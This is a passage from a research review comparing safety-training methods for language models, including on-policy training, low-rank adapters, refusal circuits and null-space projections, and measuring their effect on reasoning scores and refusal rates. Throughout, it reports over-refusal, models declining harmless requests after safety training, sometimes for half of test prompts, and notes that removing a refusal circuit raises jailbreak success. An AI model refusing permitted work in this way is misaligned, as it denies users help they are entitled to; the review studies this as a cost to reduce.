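They explain this by the distance between policies. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends towards a policy close to the original, whereas supervised examples can pull the model towards a distant one. For yes-or-no rewards, they prove under simplifying assumptions that reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy closest to the original in KL divergence. When the reward is safety, this is the conditioned policy that ThinkSafe targets.

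A small experiment tests the explanation by training a network to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing, then training it further on the digits alone. In the second stage, the network only has to tell odd from even, so it can call a 4 a 2 without penalty. The KL divergence between the old and new policies on the digits accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71 per cent in the language-model experiments. When Shenfeld and colleagues computed the correct labels closest to the original policy and used them for supervised training, the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. This strongly supports the view that the training targets cause the forgetting, although none of the tasks was safety training.

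In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with larger models. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on an arithmetic game with reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points on the game and its average score on the other tasks did not fall. With supervised training on a larger model's answers, it gained 25.5 points on the game, but its average on the other tasks, which included two safety tests, fell by 36.4. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases.

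Their results also suggest a risk for ThinkSafe. Supervised training on correct answers that the original model had written beforehand still caused severe forgetting, while generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. But their training set had no examples from the other tasks, whereas ThinkSafe includes harmless prompts to limit changes to the policy. Their default learning rate was also ten times ThinkSafe's, and at the lower rate the models forgot less but also learned less.

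The learning rate may matter more than fresh samples. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on text written either by the teacher or by the small model itself. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven unrelated tests moved by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and which model wrote the text made little difference.

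That result weakens the claim that on-policy sampling alone preserves abilities, but it doesn't contradict the case for the model's own answers, because the target in both conditions was the teacher's policy. Xie and colleagues used the same higher rate when they trained all of their model's weights, so part of the damage they attribute to foreign data may come from large updates.

### Protecting harmless prompts directly

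On-policy safety training can still cause over-refusal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to the models that Lee and colleagues used. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, over-refusal rose from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent and the reasoning score fell from 67.68 to 63.33. On Qwen3-4B, over-refusal didn't change.

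GRPO samples a group of G answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are safe or all are unsafe, none is above average and the reward gives no push. With a probability p of a safe answer, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight, this is 34 per cent at p = 0.95 and 8 per cent at p = 0.99. GRPO therefore rarely trains on prompts that the model already handles safely, which is desirable here, but it provides no training signal on prompts where the model always fails. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on one can still change the answer to another.

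Their method, Beacon, supplies written refusals for harmful prompts and applies the KL penalty only to harmless ones, so that it doesn't interfere with the corrections. On the DeepSeek model, over-refusal stayed at 0.4 per cent and the reasoning score at 67.94. The safety average was 6.27, compared with 19.09 for ThinkSafe. Beacon also changes the rewards and discards uninformative samples, so these results can't be attributed to the penalty alone. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise penalises divergence from the original model on harmless prompts while training the model to refuse when its hidden states are attacked.

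A theoretical result supports placing the penalty there. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an earlier task by the KL divergence between the old and new policies on text that the old policy generates for that task. GRPO's usual penalty covers only the current training prompts, so if those are all harmful, it doesn't directly restrain changes to an answer about train timetables.

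Lee and colleagues tried a similar penalty in a variant of ThinkSafe, replacing the usual loss on harmless answers with KL(original ‖ trained), computed over the whole vocabulary at every token. Training on sampled tokens changes the model even at the start, because the effects of individual tokens cancel only on average. The full KL is exactly zero at the start and has no effect until the model begins to drift. They compared the variant with GRPO and with on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes each answer and a frozen copy supplies the target probabilities. The frozen copy is given the refusal instruction when the prompt is harmful.

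| Method on Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

The penalty recovers the one point that ThinkSafe lost on reasoning and also improves safety. For this model at least, closely matching the original policy on stored answers works about as well as generating new answers and takes a fraction of the time.

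A developer can also protect reasoning by correcting the updates themselves. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, first train on 100 prompts with safety reasoning from a stronger model, and then use GRPO with four rewards. A grading model checks that the reasoning assesses the danger, that neither the reasoning nor the answer contains anything harmful, that the two agree, and that the refusal offers something useful. The training data also include mathematics, code and general questions. At each step they compute one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning:

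g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r.

For example, if the safety gradient is (3, −1) and the reasoning gradient is (0, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). To a first approximation, the safety update can't worsen performance on the reasoning data.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the average score over mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.50 to 64.82, while the average safety score more than doubled. But across three tests, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.67 per cent to 47.67 per cent when the model was trained without special rewards for answering such requests. This version has the same safety scores as the model in the main results, so it is evidently the same model that kept its abilities so well.

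Adding rewards for helpful answers to harmless prompts lowered the figure to 22.33 per cent, still nearly five times the original. Average safety fell from 98.99 to 96.05. The gradient correction protects what the reasoning data measure, and mathematics problems seldom test whether the model will answer a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

### Prompts unlike the training data

A good target doesn't guarantee that the trained model will match it. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much benchmark scores can change, but the limit is tight only if the model fits the target closely. They don't prove that training on a limited dataset achieves a close fit, or that the fit carries over to other kinds of prompt. Their reasoning results suggest that it often does carry over, since models trained on prompts from a safety dataset still solved mathematics problems about as well as before.

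It carries over less well to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a model trained on refusals learns to associate them with every cue in the harmful prompts, including harmless cues. If many of those prompts ask for a story, the model may start to treat a request for a story as a reason to refuse. Harmless examples can break the association only for the cues they contain, and a KL penalty has the same limit.

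Training on the model's own answers also preserves its faults. Llama Guard 3 checks only whether an answer is safe, so a needless refusal of a harmless prompt can pass the filter and become a training example. A model that has never learned to refuse may not produce good refusals even when instructed to, in which case Lee and colleagues expect that developers would still need a teacher or reinforcement learning first.

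## Third view: train throughout, but limit which weights can move

Lee and colleagues keep the adapter the same and change the training data. Other researchers keep ordinary refusal data and blame the damage on needless changes to the weights. They argue that teaching a model to refuse should take only a small change, but that full training alters every weight matrix in many ways at once, and some of those alterations disturb abilities unrelated to safety. If they are right, safety training can act on every response as long as developers limit the rank of the update, the rows of the matrices it alters, or the inputs on which it has any effect.

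### A rank-one update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, make the case for low rank. They measure how many directions a weight change ΔW uses by its stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values of ΔW) / (largest singular value)²

The singular values are the strengths of the directions in which a matrix acts. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates, while three equal strengths give 3. When the researchers fully trained a reasoning model with 14 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, the change in the weights had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. They suspected that most of this change was unnecessary, because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's hidden states can control refusal.

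A rank-1 adapter rules out most changes to a layer's output, because it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. Its weight update is a column b times a row a, so for an input h it adds (a · h)b to the output, up to a constant factor. The adapter is still applied to every input, but it has no effect when h is perpendicular to a.

They compared the two kinds of training on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They trained on DirectRefusal, the set of bare refusals that Lee and colleagues also tried. Full training ran for five passes through the data and adapter training for ten, at the same learning rate. They placed the adapter in the MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks that follow attention. After each pass, they tested safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 harmful requests, and reasoning on contest mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science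 (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems.

In the plots, full training makes all three models much safer but clearly worse at reasoning. The adapter makes them about as safe as full training does and keeps their reasoning close to the original. With the adapter, the 14B model gets slightly worse at programming, the 8B model gets slightly worse on AIME, and the 7B model improves. A second safety test, BeaverTails, shows the same pattern.

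They then looked for the smallest adapter that works, using the 14B model:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.
- **Matrices.** Adding adapters to the attention layers brought no clear benefit. Within the MLP, training only the up-projection, one of its three matrices, matched training all three and did better on programming. Training only one of the other two did worse.
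- **Layers.** Of the model's 48 layers, training only layers 17 to 32 matched training all of them on AIME and GPQA and came slightly behind on programming. Earlier or later blocks of 16 layers did worse.

The rank test also changed the multiplier α/r. Because α stayed at 16, the multiplier was 16 at rank 1 and 4 at rank 4.

Some of the apparent loss of reasoning under full training may be over-refusal, since a model that refuses a harmless coding task may still be able to do it. The usual software for the programming tests starts the model's answer with a line announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line partly because it forced the fully trained models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused.

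They don't test whether their adapter makes the model refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It may well do so, since an adapter trained on the same data made Lee and colleagues' 8B DeepSeek model refuse half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

### When low rank should help

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified model, in which a single matrix has learned a base task (reasoning) and is then trained on a new one (safety). They assume the useful inputs for the two tasks lie in perpendicular subspaces. Each task's data also contains a little noise outside its subspace.

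If full training runs until it converges, it learns the new task perfectly and wipes out the base task. The noise in the new data falls on the weights that the base task needs, and the best way to stop it from affecting the output is to set those weights to zero. A low-rank update can't afford this. It spends its few directions on the new task, where they reduce the error most, and only spare ones do harm. If the new task needs rank r₀ and the adapter has a larger rank r, then, apart from a vanishing term,

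error on the base task ≤ C · (r − r₀) / D.

Here C is the error from always predicting zero, and D is the stable rank of the base task's matrix. With three spare directions, the bound is about 2.5 per cent of C when D is 118.5 and 19 per cent when D is 15.5. Low rank should therefore work best when the new skill is simple and the old one is complex.

The result for full training depends on running it to convergence. In this model, the speed of learning the new task is proportional to the square of its signal, and the speed of erasing the base task is proportional to the square of the noise. If the noise is a tenth of the signal, erasing is a hundred times slower than learning, so stopping early would preserve most of the base task even with every weight free to move.

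They also tested the prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, measuring its ability with three language-understanding tests instead of long reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability. They attribute this to the base skill being simpler. However, they didn't measure the complexity of either skill, and the model is also much smaller than the other three.

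### Why another adapter lost eight points

In *CLEAR*, an always-on adapter lost about as much accuracy on GSM8K as full training did. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

*CLEAR* used ordinary chat models, and the Qwen2 experiment suggests that LoRA protects these less well. A reasoning model may also correct a slip during its long chain of thought. But the type of model can't be the whole explanation, because the red-flag adapter of Xhonneux and colleagues did no visible damage to a non-reasoning Llama model, despite the adapter's high rank.

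The adapter's task probably matters more. The red-flag adapter had a very narrow task. DirectRefusal trains the model to give a nearly fixed response, which a single direction might produce. The adapter in *CLEAR* had to learn more varied responses, and its training included no harmless examples to constrain it.

The adapter's rank and position may still contribute. Lee and colleagues' 8B reasoning model lost 4.7 points when they trained it on DirectRefusal with a rank-32 adapter in the attention layers, so a reasoning model and simple data were not enough to prevent a loss.

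Tuning is another possible explanation. Developers usually train adapters at a higher learning rate than full models, so using one rate for both may have put full training at a disadvantage. The results of Piskorz and colleagues show how much the rate can matter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also judge each adapter by the checkpoint with the best test scores, whereas *CLEAR* reports one result for each version.

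I expect the training data and the size of the updates to explain more of the conflict than rank does. Low rank limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but the change in one direction can still be large and can still affect harmless prompts. Training a rank-1 adapter on the data and models from *CLEAR*, at several learning rates, would test this directly.

### Training only a refusal circuit

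A developer can also choose which rows of the weight matrices to train. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for a refusal circuit, a small set of rows in the MLP layers that can produce refusals without the other MLP rows. Each row computes one number in a layer's output, so they can switch off a row without changing the rest of its matrix.

They give every row a trainable on-off switch, freeze the weights, and train the switches to minimise

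L = (refusal loss with only the circuit on) + (harmful-answer loss with only the other rows on) + 0.05 · (size of the circuit).

The first term favours rows that can produce a refusal, the second penalises leaving rows needed for refusal outside the circuit, and the third keeps the circuit small. The attention layers stay on throughout. The search uses only 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer.

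In Llama-3-8B, the circuit's 10,376 rows contain less than one per cent of the model's weights. The original model refused 48 per cent of a set of harmful prompts, the circuit alone refused all of them, and the model without the circuit refused none. This test used only harmful prompts, so the circuit could be refusing everything. Removing the circuit also raised the HarmBench attack success rate from 48.4 to 91.2 per cent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen rows raised it only to 49.1 per cent.

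Safety Circuit Alignment then trains an adapter on those rows alone:

W′ = W + MBA

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each row in the circuit and a 0 for every other row. The attention layers and the rows outside the circuit keep their original weights, but their outputs can still change because the altered rows take part in every response and affect the inputs to later layers.

Yu and colleagues compare this with ordinary DPO, which they run with a LoRA adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices, and with DPO on the same number of randomly chosen rows. Lower is better for attack success and over-refusal.

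| Model | Version | HarmBench attack success | GSM8K | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 50.31 | 50.34 | 0.8 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 16.98 | 49.51 | 2.8 |
| | Random rows | 6.92 | 47.99 | 3.6 |
| | Refusal circuit | 0.63 | 48.98 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 33.96 | 83.09 | 5.2 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 0.00 | 86.81 | 34.8 |
| | Random rows | 0.00 | 82.87 | 8.0 |
| | Refusal circuit | 0.00 | 81.73 | 17.6 |
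| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Original | 39.62 | 33.43 | 0.8 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 16.35 | 34.80 | 4.8 |
| | Random rows | 37.74 | 34.12 | 2.0 |
| | Refusal circuit | 7.55 | 33.51 | 5.6 |

Training the circuit makes Llama and Mistral much safer than ordinary DPO does, but ordinary DPO scores higher on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K for all three models. On Qwen, training the circuit reduces the number of harmless prompts refused from 87 to 44, but training random rows reduces it to 20 with the same safety score. The benefit there seems to come from training fewer rows, whichever they are. On Mistral, the choice of rows clearly matters, because training random rows hardly improves safety.

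With supervised training on refusals, the circuit looks better at preserving harmless behaviour. Training only the circuit lowers Llama's GSM8K score to 48.9 per cent, compared with 45.8 for the ordinary adapter, and raises over-refusal to only 1.6 per cent, compared with 18.8. But it also teaches the model less caution than the ordinary adapter does. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the original Llama model gives harmful answers 64.5 per cent of the time, the circuit-trained model 62.0 and the model with the ordinary adapter 50.5. The circuit-trained model may have kept some of its harmless answers because training barely changed how it responds to prompts of this kind, safe or unsafe.

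Training only a badly chosen set of rows can be worse than training all the weights. SN-Tune, an earlier method that picks safety neurons by a different rule, trained a similar number of rows and columns on the same refusals. Llama then refused 86.4 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, and its GSM8K score fell to 31.5.

The Llama and Qwen models here had been pretrained but not yet trained for chat. These results therefore show how to add refusal to a new model, and are weaker evidence about preserving the safe answers of an already aligned model.

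### Updates that ignore harmless inputs

A developer can require the update to have no effect on harmless inputs, rather than limit the number of weights that move. If ΔWh = 0 for every hidden state h that harmless prompts produce at a layer, then (W + ΔW)h = Wh, and the layer's output for those prompts doesn't change. If this holds at every layer, the whole network's output doesn't change either, because each layer receives the same input as before. This would preserve the original policy in the strictest sense without a gate.

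A two-dimensional example shows how it works and where it fails. Suppose that harmless prompts give the hidden state (1, 0) and harmful ones give (1, 1). An update that adds c times the second coordinate to the output adds nothing for the harmless prompts and c for the harmful ones. If some other harmless prompts give (0, 1), the update must be zero for them too, so c must be zero. No other linear update can change the output for the harmful prompts either, because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an update that is zero for both is also zero for their sum.

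A gate could still tell these inputs apart because, unlike a linear update, it can have a threshold. It could switch on only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5, which happens only for (1, 1).

The updates that satisfy the condition form the null space of the harmless states. In a real model, thousands of harmless states will usually use every direction at least slightly, which leaves no exact null space, so researchers approximate it. They collect the harmless states as the columns of a matrix K and compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the harmless states, taken together, use that direction. Researchers treat the directions with small eigenvalues as unused and project the update onto them. A direction that only a few harmless prompts use may be treated as unused, and the update can then change how the model handles those prompts.

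In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply this to reinforcement learning. They run the original model on 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and code, and compute the projection once for each weight matrix. During safety training with GRPO, they project every gradient before using it and drop the usual KL penalty. Projection never reverses a gradient, so the projected gradient still improves safety to a first approximation unless it is zero.

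On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HarmBench attack success fell from 7.5 to 0.2 per cent. GSM8K rose from 75.4 to 76.4, and MMLU fell from 63.8 to 63.6. DPO on safety labels lowered GSM8K to 62.6. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success fell from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent, and GSM8K stayed at about 82. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, where Llama's win rate fell from 96.2 to 93.2 per cent.

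These are strong results, but the mathematics examples used for the projection came from GSM8K itself, so the method should protect that score best. None of the fourteen benchmarks measures over-refusal. A rival method, BFPO, which mixes general data into the training, also preserved mathematics performance, scoring 78.3 on GSM8K with Llama, though its attack success rate was higher, at 4.2 per cent.

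The conflict from the two-dimensional example also appears at full scale. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined. More examples leave fewer unused directions. Their plots also suggest that the projected training moved the weights further than ordinary GRPO did, so preserving harmless behaviour doesn't require keeping the weights close to where they started.

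*AlphaSteer* leaves the weights frozen and changes the hidden states as the model runs. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, start with a refusal vector r, the average hidden state on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on prompts that it answers. Adding r to every hidden state makes the model refuse almost everything. They instead add λΔh, where λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix fitted so that

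Δh ≈ 0 for harmless prompts, and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones.

They estimate the null space from about 14,000 harmless prompts, treating the 60 per cent of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as unused. They then fit Δ within that space by least squares. Higher numbers are better throughout the table.

| Model | Version | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
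| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| | Refusal vector everywhere | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 |
| | Refusal vector everywhere | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
| | Refusal vector everywhere | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 |

The projection prevents nearly all the damage the refusal vector does without it. Over-refusal still rises on all three models, by three, four and seven prompts out of 250. The GSM8K scores are all whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 100 problems. In a sample that small, a three-point change means little.

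In an independent comparison, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports worse trade-offs for *AlphaSteer* on three models than for a method that scales its steering by a separate gate value for each token. *AlphaSteer*'s largest loss was on Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost none.

Another version of the idea protects general ability through gradients instead of hidden states. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) computes gradients on several small general datasets and removes the part of each safety update that lies in the subspace those gradients span. To a first approximation, this leaves the loss on those datasets unchanged. This guarantee is weaker than ΔWh = 0, which fixes the layer's output, but it restricts safety updates less.

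### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

All these methods need a way to change unsafe behaviour without changing much else. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that such a way exists in the form many defences assume. They ran four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

In the first, they took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment and found its strongest directions. They then trained the aligned model further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered mainly for the harmful update. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions raised mathematics accuracy to 53 per cent, compared with 50 for random directions. Harmfulness,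 on a scale from 1 to 5, rose to 1.80, compared with about 1.65. The strongest directions made both kinds of training more effective.

The pattern is less even on Llama 2 7B. The strongest quarter of the directions produced 36 per cent of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 per cent for random directions. They also produced 40 per cent of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30 per cent for random directions. The alignment directions in that model do seem to matter more for harmful training, but they are far from specific to it.

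The second experiment used a training mixture of four parts mathematics to one part harmful answers and removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but mathematics accuracy also fell, and by more than when random directions were removed.

Next they measured how much the main subspaces of different updates overlap, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if a safety subspace exists, their updates should overlap strongly. The strongest overlap was instead between the harmful and mathematics updates. In models trained only for safety, it was between the safety and mathematics updates.

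The last experiment compared hidden states on mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The hidden states for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

These findings, and one of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's own experiments, count against their theory's assumption that safety and reasoning use perpendicular subspaces. In that experiment, they removed from a trained adapter everything that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights, on both the input and output sides. Safety was lower until they scaled up what was left, so the adapter had relied partly on directions that the original model also used heavily. After scaling, the trade-off improved slightly on some reasoning tests and worsened slightly on one programming test.

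Safety doesn't seem to be located in a single refusal circuit either. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same model, the circuits they found shared only 26 per cent of their rows on average, though each could produce refusals.

But null-space methods can work without a subspace that belongs only to safety. They need a direction that harmful prompts use and harmless ones barely do. Such a direction can exist even if the two groups' main directions nearly coincide. Suppose harmless prompts give (1, 0) and harmful ones give (3, 1). The two directions score 0.9 on the overlap measure of Ponkshe and colleagues, yet an update that depends only on the second coordinate doesn't affect the harmless prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues mostly measure the strongest directions, while null-space methods work in the weakest ones.

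Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works, but they reply that it shows only that some directions strongly affect refusal at particular layers of one fixed model. It doesn't follow that the same directions will still control refusal, and nothing else, after further training. A developer who relies on a null space may therefore have to recompute it for each new version of the model, using examples of every kind of harmless request whose answers the update should not change.

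## How much ordinary safety training changes answers that were already safe

Gates, self-written training data and null-space projections are all meant to keep ordinary safety training from damaging answers that needed no correction. Some experiments have found severe damage and others almost none, depending largely on what the researchers trained on and what they counted as a change.

### From alignment tax to safety tax

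Xie and colleagues credit the first study of the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in 2021 that mild interventions, such as a prompt showing how a good assistant behaves, did not weaken large models. In 2022 OpenAI found an alignment tax in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some pretraining data into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced the losses. OpenAI trained InstructGPT mainly to follow instructions, so safety was at most one of the causes.

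Researchers usually define the tax as a difference between benchmark scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines it as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score afterwards. Sun and colleagues, who built SAVeR², count only losses, so the tax is zero for a model whose score rises. If the tests contain only mathematics and science, neither definition covers needless refusals, changes in wording, or changes in the probabilities behind an answer.

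### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Safety Tax* whether developers can make a reasoning model safe without weakening its reasoning. They assumed a two-stage training process, simplified from the one DeepSeek described for its R1 model. Reasoning training first teaches a chat model to think at length before answering, and safety alignment then teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

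They skipped the first stage by downloading three finished reasoning models, s1.1, LIMO and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion weights and all derived from the same Qwen chat model. For the second stage, they trained all the weights for five passes through one of two sets of 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. They built the first set, DirectRefusal, themselves, and its reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!" The second was a sample from SafeChain, with long reasoning that varies with the request.

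The table shows the results for s1.1. MATH500, like AIME24, is a set of mathematics problems. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
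| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points. That is more than reasoning training had added, so the model ended up worse at these problems than the chat model it came from. On MATH500 alone, its correct answers fell from 458 to 244. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7.1 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers.

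The other two models lost about 15 points each on GPQA after DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point, or two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, which would be early, tentative support for training a model on its own text. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer, as its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

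Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. They limit this claim to the two-stage pipeline and note that it may not hold for reinforcement learning. The result is also limited because both training sets consist entirely of harmful prompts, so the second stage includes no examples of how to answer harmless ones.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

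Xie and colleagues, including Huang, repeated the training of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal. GPQA fell from 60.1 to 35.4 per cent, almost exactly as before, and the average over four reasoning tests fell from 68.4 to 47.0. Having the model put the refusals into its own words before training avoided more than half of that drop in the average, which fell only to 60.1, but the safety score was 93.9 instead of 97.0.

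Even safety training on data from another model can leave reasoning scores nearly unchanged. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a distilled DeepSeek model with seven billion weights on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 teacher-written examples. The model's average over four reasoning tests stayed at 54.5 per cent, while its refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a large set of risky requests, rose from 26 to 59 per cent. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same data, the model lost 17 points. Their learning rate was ten times as high, and their model was not from the DeepSeek family, whose R1 model generated STAR-1's reasoning. Either difference could explain the gap.

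Jia and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts, with a separate model scoring each answer. The refusal rate on AIR-Bench reached 66 per cent and the reasoning average rose to 55.9. On Qwen3-8B, refusals rose from 40 to 58 per cent and the reasoning average from 67.7 to 68.5. So, at least as measured by mathematics and science scores, not every kind of safety training carries the tax that Huang and colleagues found.

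A model that is already fairly safe may also lose little. Sun and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already resisted 84 per cent of the jailbreaks in their WildJailbreak sample. It then resisted all of them, and its MATH500 score fell from 95.4 to 95.0, a difference of two problems. The full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, which is a small loss, but a real one if they used the full exam.

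The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming "unavoidable utility loss".

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal varies much more than reasoning does. Sun and colleagues compared several safety-trained versions of the seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model on three sets of harmless prompts and two sets of harmful ones:

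| Safety training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 52 |
| SafeChain | 2 | 59 |
| STAR-1 | 35 | 94 |
| R1-Act | 49 | 79 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65 | 97 |

The version trained with SafeChain refused fewer harmless requests than the original, but it was hardly any safer. However, a safer model does not always refuse more harmless requests. The STAR-1 version handled more harmful requests safely than the R1-Act version and also refused fewer harmless ones.

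Xie and colleagues give a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because the original s1.1-7B answered every harmless XSTest prompt. After training on the full DirectRefusal or STAR-1 dataset, it answered only about half of them. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, whose reasoning first judges whether a request is harmful, it answered 81 per cent. But after training on only ten R1-ACT examples, all with harmful prompts, it answered 44 per cent. Both R1-ACT sets use the same format, so the harmless examples in the full dataset probably explain the difference.

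Safety training can also make a model comply with more harmless prompts. After the training in *ReSI* (2026), a Qwen model complied with 98.8 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 96.0, and a DeepSeek model with 98.4 per cent, up from 96.4. Compliance fell by 2.8 points for two other models, Ministral and Safin. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so these changes amount to only five to seven prompts per model, and they come from single runs. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, fell by one to two points for all four models.

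Large AI developers often report refusals of harmless requests in their system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Those figures describe the finished model, so they combine the effects of pretraining, instruction training, reinforcement learning for other skills and safety training. Comparing one release with the next doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, since developers usually change much else between releases. Isolating it would require testing a copy of the same model from just before safety training on the same prompts.

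### Steady averages, different answers

Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 problems. After safety training, it fails 40 that it used to solve and solves 40 that it used to fail. Its score is still 80 per cent, although 80 results, or 16 per cent, have switched between right and wrong. The score reflects only the difference between gains and losses, not their total. Counting the switches would still miss cases where the model reaches the same result by a different route.

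Averaging several tests together can hide even more. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models in several ways on the same prompts, updating all the weights. One method, ThinkSafe, used stored answers. In another, on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote new answers throughout training, and the frozen copy that supplied the targets was also told to help when the prompt was harmless.

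Lower is better in all columns except the last. The WildJailbreak column covers only prompts that the dataset labels harmless.

| Model | Version | HarmBench, harmful answers | XSTest, refusals | WildJailbreak, refusals | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Original | 83.20 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 51.72 |
| | Stored answers | 7.58 | 5.07 | 24.44 | 44.32 |
| | New answers | 4.42 | 5.20 | 7.62 | 47.98 |
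| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 63.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 71.42 |
| | Stored answers | 8.75 | 1.60 | 7.62 | 67.78 |
| | New answers | 0.25 | 2.93 | 20.79 | 72.00 |
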